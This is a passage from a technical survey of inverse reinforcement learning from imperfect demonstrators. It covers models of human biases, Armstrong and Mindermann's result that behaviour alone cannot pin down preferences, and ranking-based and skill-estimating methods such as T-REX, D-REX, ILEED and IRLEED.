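Even without a neural network, the two classic methods can infer a preference from what is only a habit. Suppose route A is better than route B by 1, but the driver learned B first and still takes it on 70 of 100 trips. The maximum-entropy model infers that B is better by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With β = 1 and the same two hypotheses as before (A is better by 1, or B is), the Bayesian method gives odds of e^40 to 1 in favour of B.

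An app that plans with either inference always recommends B. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, this lowers the driver's average value per trip from 0.3 to 0.

A habit is a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction each time, and no positive β can represent it. The observer needs a different behavioural model. In 2015 researchers began to build models of particular mistakes that psychologists and economists had documented.

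### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model could predict a daily smoker's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the smoker values, because the smoker may wish to quit. They modelled people who have false beliefs and people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer.

They modeled the changing preferences with hyperbolic discounting. In an ordinary MDP, a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, so a person who plans to wait for the larger of two rewards will still want to wait when the time comes. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and t in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44,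 so the person plans to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day takes the $100 instead.

A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" planner does and avoids situations that would lead to it. Evans and colleagues illustrated the difference with an example of people choosing a restaurant in a small grid of streets. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards.

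For example, suppose donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while a meal at the vegetarian café is worth −10 and then 20, so the café is better by 10 in total. Alice, who is naive, starts eight steps from the café on a street that passes a donut shop after six steps. With k = 1, the donuts are worth 10/7 − 10/8 = 0.18 to her at the start and the café is worth −10/9 + 20/10 = 0.89, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the donut shop and three from the café, the donuts are worth 1.67 and the café 1.5, so she goes in for donuts. Beth, who is sophisticated and has the same preferences, takes a longer street that avoids the donut shop.

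To infer preferences from such walks, Evans and colleagues put uniform priors on the value of each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which ones are open, how strongly the person discounts, the amount of random noise, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or consistent. They then applied Bayes' theorem, much as Ramachandran and Amir had done for rewards alone.

Alice's walk would be strange for a consistent planner, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. The model inferred that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

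In a third example, someone ate donuts on two of three outings and took the longer route to the café on the other. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers donuts, while the full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

Because the pedestrians were fictional, Evans and colleagues could not check the model against their true preferences, so they compared it with people who saw the same maps. In one experiment, 120 people saw two outings that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, people who had not seen those outings wrote their own explanations, and both they and the model ranked false beliefs and plain preferences as more plausible than temptation. In the third, 50 people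 judged the person who ate donuts twice, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café.

The last comparison is weak support for the model. The margin of error on the 54 per cent is 7 points, so there may have been no real majority. A share of people is also not a probability, since a group split between two confident camps would give the same figure as a group in which everyone is unsure. People can also be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

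Other papers model other limits. A 2015 workshop paper from the same group covers people who plan only a few steps ahead. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) treats a person as two decision-makers with different priorities and describes how ordinary IRL can mislead an observer of such a person. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob et al. (2024) estimated how much computation people put into their decisions. Their models predicted routes, chess moves and the intended meaning of remarks at least as well as Boltzmann models did, and the estimates for chess players were related to their skill.

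### Worse than having no data

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight departures from perfect rationality in a single framework. They started from the ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

They then changed one part at a time.

| Part of the equation | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Random slips (Boltzmann rationality) |
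| The transition probabilities | Overestimating one's control over chance events, or being optimistic or pessimistic about them |
| The rewards | Weighing losses more heavily than gains, with less sensitivity to large amounts of either |
| The sum of present and future rewards | Caring about the best moment of an experience more than its total |
| The discounting | Planning only a few steps ahead, discounting too heavily, or discounting hyperbolically |

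Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases and doesn't know the person's true reward function. They calculated the exact posterior over a set of possible rewards and scored it by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward.

In the habitual driver example, both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, so the log loss is ln 2, or 0.69. After a hundred trips it is 40, which is worse than if the observer had ignored the driver.

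In the simulations too, inferences were much worse when the observer assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 than when it used the correct model, and they could be worse than the prior. In one example, a person on a slippery grid plans at most four steps ahead, so they go for a nearby reward, the only one they can reach within that horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the more distant reward can't be much larger.

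An observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true even when the observer mistook a short planning horizon for heavy discounting, or the reverse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) bounds the error in the inferred reward in terms of the error in the model of the person, and its tests on grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander were also encouraging. Later theorems establish exactly which errors in the model are harmless.

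### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues found that biased people were often easier to learn from than rational ones when the learner modelled the bias correctly. A perfectly rational driver takes route A every time, whether A is better by 1 or by 3, so the trips show only which route is better. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes B on 27 per cent of trips in the first case and 5 per cent in the second, so an observer who knows β and has seen enough trips can tell the two cases apart. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems an observer can learn nothing about which reward is the true one from rational behaviour, but can identify it exactly from the Boltzmann-rational policy.

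They also tested this on 20 small random MDPs with 64 possible reward functions each. For seven of the eight biases, 30 steps of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of rational behaviour for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was the bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

In a driving simulator, an observer watched a driver merge between two cars and inferred which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, compared with ln 4 = 1.386 for an observer with no data. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

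The observer in the driving test knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on a precise model of the person's irrationality, and that they tested it mostly on small artificial problems. A mistake is also informative only if it depends on the reward. A driver who takes B from pure habit would take it whatever A was worth, so an observer who knows about the habit can learn nothing about the reward from those trips.

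Uncertainty about outcomes can also help an observer infer preferences. If a doctor considers missing a disease four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 20 per cent. The decision to treat a patient at 99 per cent reveals almost nothing about this threshold, while decisions about patients near 20 per cent reveal a lot. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that preferences are easier to identify from more uncertain decisions, and that an observer can identify them exactly even when the decision-maker is not optimal.

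People may also choose unusual actions in order to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, modelled a teacher who picks a demonstration according to how well it would lead an observer to the right reward:

P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | demonstration)^α

At a high α, the teacher almost always picks the most revealing demonstration. The teacher's imagined observer assumes an ordinary Boltzmann-rational expert.

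In one of their experiments, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each colour was either safe or took away two points. Some participants only had to score points. Others, the teachers, knew that another person would watch their path and use it to work out which colours were safe. The teachers wandered over the safe colours. They returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. A standard IRL algorithm, designed for people who are simply doing the task, learned the true rewards better from the teachers than from the other group.

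Safe tiles carried no penalty, so the teachers could take detours without losing points, and the two groups scored about the same. Among equally good paths, the teachers chose the ones that revealed the most. Ho and colleagues also helped the algorithm by not allowing it to give any colour a positive reward. Without that restriction, it might have inferred a positive reward for the tiles where the teachers lingered.

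### A habit as a single choice

The Boltzmann-rational model does badly with habits partly because it treats every trip as a new decision. Laidlaw and Dragan assumed instead that a person chooses a whole policy once and then follows it. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, the probability of a policy is

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected return of π)

multiplied by a starting weight that, at the setting they used, favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Each action the person takes is then evidence about which policy they are following.

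Suppose the observer already knows that route A is better by 1. With β = 1 and equal starting weights on the two routes, the policy distribution gives a 33 per cent chance that the driver takes B on the first trip. If the driver does, the chance of B on the second trip rises to 79 per cent. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts a 27 per cent chance of B for each trip.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They knew the reward, so they tested how well the model predicted the players' next actions. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained by imitation on a separate set of recordings, although it had less than three minutes of data on each player.

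They also trained artificial partners to cook with a simulated human. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model. But partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the improvement probably didn't come from adapting to individual habits.

Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work, but the two-route example suggests how their model would change it. The model treats a policy as one choice, so the hundred trips count as one piece of evidence about the reward. The odds in favour of B are then about e^0.4, or 1.5 to 1, instead of e^40, and stay near that after a thousand trips. The observer is much less confident but still leans towards the wrong route, because this model also assumes that people are usually close to optimal.

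### Any reward can explain any behaviour

In all this work, a researcher decides in advance which mistakes the expert can make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could instead infer the mistakes and the reward together.

They described a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) equals the person's policy π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and so can already predict every action.

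Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π is compatible with any reward. A driver who always takes B might therefore prefer B, prefer A or be indifferent, depending on the assumed planner.

This ambiguity is more serious than the one Ng and Russell found in 2000. If an expert is optimal, an observer can remove most of that ambiguity by watching the expert in enough different environments. More environments don't help here, because for every reward, some planner reproduces the expert's behaviour in all of them.

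The ambiguity can also lead the learner to a policy with high regret, meaning one that loses a lot of value compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann used a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies, so that this gap is the largest possible regret. The learner's regret under R is its distance from the top of the gap, and its regret under −R is its distance from the bottom. The two add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

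In the driver example, suppose the better route is worth 1 and the worse one −1. A learner who always takes A loses 2 if B is better. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in either case, and no policy has a better worst case. The bound covers only the worst case, so a learner may usually do better. If some rewards are more plausible than others, the learner can do better on average, but it can't tell which ones are more plausible from the behaviour alone.

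### Simple explanations that are wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They found three absurd pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

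- The person has no preferences, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 otherwise, and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 otherwise, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For the driver who always takes B, these describe someone who doesn't care which route they take, someone who values taking B for its own sake, and someone who hates taking B and always does what they hate.

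The absurd planner-reward pairs are about as simple as any explanation of π can be. In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward produces π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π itself. Each absurd pair is π plus a few lines of code. A realistic description of a person would need much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

The observer also can't tell a reward from its opposite. Any compatible pair (p, R) has a counterpart with reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what p does. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the second program is only slightly longer. An assistant that chose the wrong pair would work towards the opposite of what the person wants.

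Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the habitual driver's hundred trips determine only the product of β and B's advantage over A, which is 0.85. The trips fit equally well if β is 1 and B is better by 0.85, or if β is −1 and A is better by 0.85. The classic methods rule out the second explanation by requiring β to be positive. Nothing in the trips supports that requirement, and the second explanation is closer to the truth for this driver.

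Armstrong and Mindermann proved some of these steps and argued informally for others. They proved Theorem 1, and also that the three absurd pairs and the sign-flipped pair are compatible with the behaviour. Their claims about simplicity (Propositions 7 and 8) depend on the programming language. They call a language "c-reasonable" if converting any pair into one of these alternatives adds at most c to the length of the program. For such a language, they proved that the complexity of the absurd pairs is within c of the simplest possible, and that the complexity of a sign-flipped pair is within c of the original's.

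Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that the languages people use are reasonable for a small c. They argue that the conversions need only short programs in any sensible language, which is plausible, since one of them only adds two minus signs. But someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long one. They acknowledge this, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

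The claim that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about them. For example, irrelevant numbers have a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of this bias would have to give the size of each effect. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and between occasions for the same person. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) returned to the idea that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does.

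The argument about the sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the correct pair were the simplest of all, the sign-flipped pair would be almost as simple.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as program length, the first absurd pair is still among the simplest, and under some further assumptions so are the other two. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each absurd pair has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd pairs could divide the complexity evenly.

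People still infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. Examples include the requirement that β be positive and the list of biases that Evans and colleagues allowed.

Another candidate is an assumption about how a person's reasoning reveals what they want. Suppose Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win, and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win so that he is flattered, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner could tell which outcome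 she wanted. Knowing which parts of her thinking refer to the cards, however, takes further assumptions.

### Learning the mistakes from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a learner needs. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Modeling mistakes as random does not reveal which explanation is correct.

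The slides for the talk *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference* credit Paul Christiano with the objection that a noisy-rational model limits a learner to human performance, because the learner has no information about how the human went wrong. But a learner can do better than a human who makes random slips, since it can avoid them by planning with the inferred reward. It can also do worse than a human whose mistakes are systematic, as the app did with the habitual driver.

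Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because a planner that minimizes reward instead of maximizing it can be just as consistent. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner was a neural network designed to imitate value iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs. It takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. In the version with known rewards, the learner worked in two stages:

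1. Train the network on 7,000 tasks for which the learner has both the reward and the person's policy, so that it learns to plan as the person does.
2. Fix the network, and for each of 1,000 new tasks adjust the reward until the network's output matches the person's policy.

The version for near-optimal people did not use known rewards. The learner first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and used it to estimate the rewards. It then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together to fit the person's behaviour.

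Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people navigating a grid, and a noisy version of each. The table below shows what fraction of the maximum reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward. The method in the last column replaces the neural network with almost exact planning and assumes the person is optimal.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-optimal start | Assume optimal, accurate planner |
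|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Plans a few steps ahead | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Naive discounter, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

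On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But for people without noise, even biased ones, assuming optimality and planning accurately worked better than learning the planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners hurt performance more than learning the bias helped it.

The systematic errors in this test were also mild. The assumption of optimality failed badly mainly when people were noisy, a problem the 2007 and 2008 methods had already addressed. Shah and colleagues suggest that most of the biased people still ended up at the best location on the map, so a learner that misunderstood their route could still infer where they wanted to go. The habitual driver is a harder case because that driver usually ends up with the worse option.

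When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start and trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, the robot earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. Yet this network predicted behaviour better than the others. On new maps with the same rewards, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal person's actions correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. The robot earned the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on their behaviour. If so, the network had learned something like the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, in which the planner predicts people well regardless of what they want.

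Both extra assumptions are hard to check for real people. To know someone's reward in 7,000 tasks, a researcher would have to set the rewards, for example by paying for results, and people may plan differently when they are playing for points. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases across tasks, since people may have separate rules of thumb for each. The graduate student who is always too optimistic about deadlines may be realistic about traffic. There may also be no general form of bias for a planner to learn. *What are biases, anyway?* describes attempts to build toy examples of biased agents and finds that the word "bias" covers several kinds of mathematical object.

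## Learning from rankings and estimates of skill (2016 onwards)

Shah and colleagues could learn people's mistakes only if they already knew the people's rewards in some tasks, or assumed the people were close to optimal. Other researchers have looked for information that is easier to collect, such as whether a demonstration succeeded, which of two demonstrations was better, or who gave each one.

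Much of this work responds to a criticism by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They argued that IRL searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor learner. They accepted that maximum-entropy methods tolerate occasional mistakes, but said that the learner's performance remains "explicitly tied to the performance of the demonstrator".

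### Can a learner beat its demonstrator?

The criticism is correct for a learner that acts according to the fitted maximum-entropy policy, which earns the same average reward as the expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) state in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that a learner earns a group's average reward if it pools the same number of trajectories from every demonstrator. For example, if one driver takes the better route A on 80 per cent of trips and another takes it on 40 per cent, the learner takes it on 60 per cent.

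But a learner can also plan the best policy for the inferred reward. That policy always takes A for the driver who takes A on 80 per cent of trips, and so beats the driver. It always takes B for the habitual driver, who takes this worse route on 70 of 100 trips, and so does worse than the driver. The classic methods can therefore beat an expert whose errors are random, but the criticism understates the problem when the errors are systematic.

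### Labelled failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, gave the learner one set of successful demonstrations and one set of failed ones. They pointed out that such labels are often easy to get. Someone learning to drive produces both kinds, and an observer can tell them apart without being able to write down a reward function.

Their method extends maximum-causal-entropy IRL. The reward has two sets of weights, one for each set of demonstrations, which the learner adds together. It adjusts the success weights in the usual way, until its feature averages match those of the successes. The failure weights have a formula:

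failure weights = (learner's feature averages − failures' feature averages) / λ

If the learner collides with people less often than in the failed demonstrations, the weight on collisions is negative, which pushes the learner further from the failures. The constant λ determines how much the failures count. Shiarlis and colleagues started with a large λ and reduced it gradually, because otherwise the weights could oscillate. Matching the successes remains a strict requirement, so the failures matter mainly where the successes do not determine the reward, such as in situations they never covered.

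In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The learner saw successful and failed demonstrations from only five starting states. From new starting states, its policy earned more of the true reward than one learned from successes alone, even when the failed runs reached the target and their only mistake was not avoiding the obstacle.

For a test based on real data, an expert steered a telepresence robot past people 47 times. The researchers recorded 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted a reward to each set, treated both as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. The method again did better, but the demonstrators were fitted models. The failures in all these tests also came from a demonstrator pursuing a different goal, whereas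 most real failures are attempts at the right goal that went wrong.

Labels would help with the habitual driver. If the driver marks the 70 trips by B as failures, the learner matches only the 30 trips by A. Labels wouldn't help if the driver takes B because of a mistaken belief about traffic, since that driver would mark the trips by A as failures.

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a Bayesian version of the idea, using failed attempts as extra constraints on the reward. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) rewards an agent for behaving differently from recorded failures.

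### Ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues wanted a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), takes a list of demonstrations in order from worst to best and trains a neural network to give higher total reward to the better ones. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two paths, the model's probability that a judge ranks the second path higher is

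exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the maximum-entropy formula of 2008 for a choice between only two paths. Z, the sum over all possible paths, has only two terms, so the learner doesn't need to solve an MDP or know how the environment works. Fitting the reward becomes an ordinary classification problem. Developers of language models use the same formula when they train reward models on people's choices between two answers.

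Learning from rankings therefore relies on assumptions about how well people judge rather than how well they act. The habitual driver may know that A is better. If the driver ranks a trip by A above a trip by B in nine comparisons out of ten, the fitted reward favours A by ln 9, or about 2.2, however rarely the driver takes A. But if the driver wrongly believes that B is faster and ranks it higher, the learner infers the wrong preference, just as it would from the driver's behaviour.

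For their main tests, Brown and colleagues generated demonstrations by training a reinforcement learning agent on the true reward and saving a copy of it at regular intervals. The demonstrations ranged from very poor to fairly good. They gave T-REX only some of the worst, ranked by their true scores. To get enough training data from so few demonstrations, they sampled 5,000 random pairs of 50-step excerpts and assumed that the excerpt from the better demonstration was the better one, which must have been wrong for some pairs. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward plus a standard penalty for effort.

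The table shows how far three simulated robots travelled. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator so closely that a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. "Ranked by time" means T-REX received the demonstrations in the order the learning agent produced them, without scores.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by time | GAIL | Agent trained on the true reward |
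|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
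| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and twice came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It failed badly on the better set of Ant demonstrations, where the learned reward was only loosely related to the true one. GAIL, which is designed only to imitate, also beat the best demonstration in all three Hopper cases, so imitation can sometimes produce a learner that outperforms the demonstrator.

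T-REX was trained on 12 ranked demonstrations for each of eight Atari games. In the best of three training runs per game, it beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled the demonstration's score in four. It scored 221 against 32 in Breakout, but 0 against 13,235 in Hero. These results were striking in 2019, when adversarial IRL methods failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations, but are now mainly of historical interest. The largest gain, 32,346 against 800 in Q\*bert, came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward in that game matched the true score poorly, so the result is weak evidence about whether T-REX had learned the goal.

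Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, ranked by game score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games. It lost in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where the player has to navigate a maze while pursuing several aims.

Further experiments tested T-REX on rankings that contained errors. On the Hopper task, the researchers swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random, and T-REX kept working well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid crowd workers to watch pairs of Atari videos and pick the better performance, with six judgements per pair and a majority vote. The labels were 59 to 88 per cent accurate, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, it scored almost nothing.

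A majority vote removes mistakes that workers make independently, but not mistakes that most of them share. If most workers prefer a flashy style of play that scores badly, collecting more votes makes the wrong label more likely.

### Rankings without a judge

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, explained why rankings provide information that optimal behaviour does not. Suppose a driver always takes route A, but could also take B, which is slightly worse, or C, which is terrible. The driver's behaviour is consistent with a reward function under which B and C are equally bad, and a learner with that function may choose C if A closes. Ranking a trip by B above a trip by C rules this function out. Under simplifying assumptions, they showed that each correct comparison between random paths removes about half of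 the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons remove about 99 per cent.

Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), produces such rankings without asking anyone:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state (behavioural cloning).
2. Run this policy with various amounts of noise, replacing a fraction ε of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more noise.
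4. Learn a reward from these rankings with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

The ranking is correct if adding noise makes the policy worse, which requires the demonstrator to be better than random. For the driver who takes A on 80 per cent of trips, increasing ε from 0 to 1 lowers the share of A from 80 to 50 per cent. Trips by A are more common in the higher-ranked runs, so the learner concludes that A is better. The assumption fails for the habitual driver, who does worse than random choice. The same increase in ε raises this driver's share of A from 30 to 50 per cent, so the learner wrongly concludes that A is worse.

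The assumption can also hold for a demonstrator's behaviour as a whole but fail for part of it. For example, a driver may be far better than random but make the same wrong turn on every trip. Noise makes the wrong turn rarer, so it is most common in the higher-ranked runs and can receive a positive reward.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward in any state. Let g be the largest difference, for any feature, between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the truly optimal policy. If the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1, the learner beats the demonstrator whenever

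optimal value − demonstrator's value > g + 2e / (1 − γ)

The right side is the most that the learned policy can lose compared with the optimal one. In the motorway example, where γ is 0.9 and the optimal driver earns 10, an error of 0.05 per state makes the second term 1. Even if g is zero, the theorem guarantees an improvement only over drivers who earn less than 9. A bad demonstrator is easier to beat, but the learned reward must still be accurate, and the theorem gives no method for learning an accurate reward from bad demonstrations. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because doing so requires the true reward.

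In the experiments, the demonstrator was a partly trained agent, and the learner saw one demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, by 77 per cent for Hopper and 418 per cent for HalfCheetah. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the demonstrations averaged 3.7. D-REX exploited a known loophole in Q\*bert, and its average gain on the other six Atari games was 39 per cent. As with T-REX on Atari, these scores are the best of three training runs.

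### Estimating who is skilled

Large collections of demonstrations often come from many people, and the records usually show who did what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used this to estimate each person's skill without labels or rankings. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy directly, without a reward. It treats each demonstrator's choices as a mixture of the optimal policy π\* and random choice:

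P(a|s) = ρ π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

The skill ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on both the person and the state. ILEED searches for the π\* and the skill levels that together make the record most probable.

Several combinations of optimal policy and skill levels can fit the same demonstrations equally well. Suppose one driver takes A on 80 per cent of trips and another on 60 per cent. The optimal policy could always take A, with the drivers' skills at 0.6 and 0.2, or it could take A 80 per cent of the time, with the first driver's skill at 1 and the second's at 1/3. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the optimal policy is unique under certain conditions, including that the learner already knows which skills each state requires.

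In one test of ILEED, each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at a different task and acted almost randomly in the other two. The learned policy combined their strengths and scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators were right at least half the time in their weaker tasks, ILEED no longer beat the best of them. In another test, it correctly ranked five groups of online chess players by strength from their endgame moves alone. On a robot task with demonstrations from six people, it succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average over seven selections of the data, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best method that treated all demonstrators alike. When both methods used all the demonstrations, they tied at 78.0 per cent.

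ILEED infers skill from agreement among the demonstrators. Suppose one good driver takes A on 80 of 100 trips, and several habitual drivers each take it on 30 of 100. With two habitual drivers, the best fit is that A is right and the habitual drivers have no skill, but adding a third changes the best fit to B being right and the good driver having no skill.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, adds a model of systematic error. Demonstrator i has a personal β, and acts on a reward that differs from the true one by a personal bias εᵢ:

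P(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Q_soft(s,a)), where Q_soft uses the reward (θ + εᵢ)·f

The method fits the shared weights θ together with every βᵢ and εᵢ. More consistent demonstrators have more influence on θ. Without further restrictions, the shared reward could be zero while the biases explain all the demonstrations, so a penalty keeps the biases small. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that people's biases roughly cancel out. With every β fixed at 1 and a small penalty on the square of each bias, the shared reward is close to the average of what the drivers seem to want, so two habitual drivers are enough to outweigh the good one.

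In tests on small grids, IRLEED earned 30 per cent more reward on average than maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all demonstrations alike. The advantage was largest when demonstrators had strong biases but acted consistently on them. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. They acknowledge that the best fit isn't unique and that IRLEED isn't guaranteed to recover a more accurate reward than ordinary IRL.

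### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

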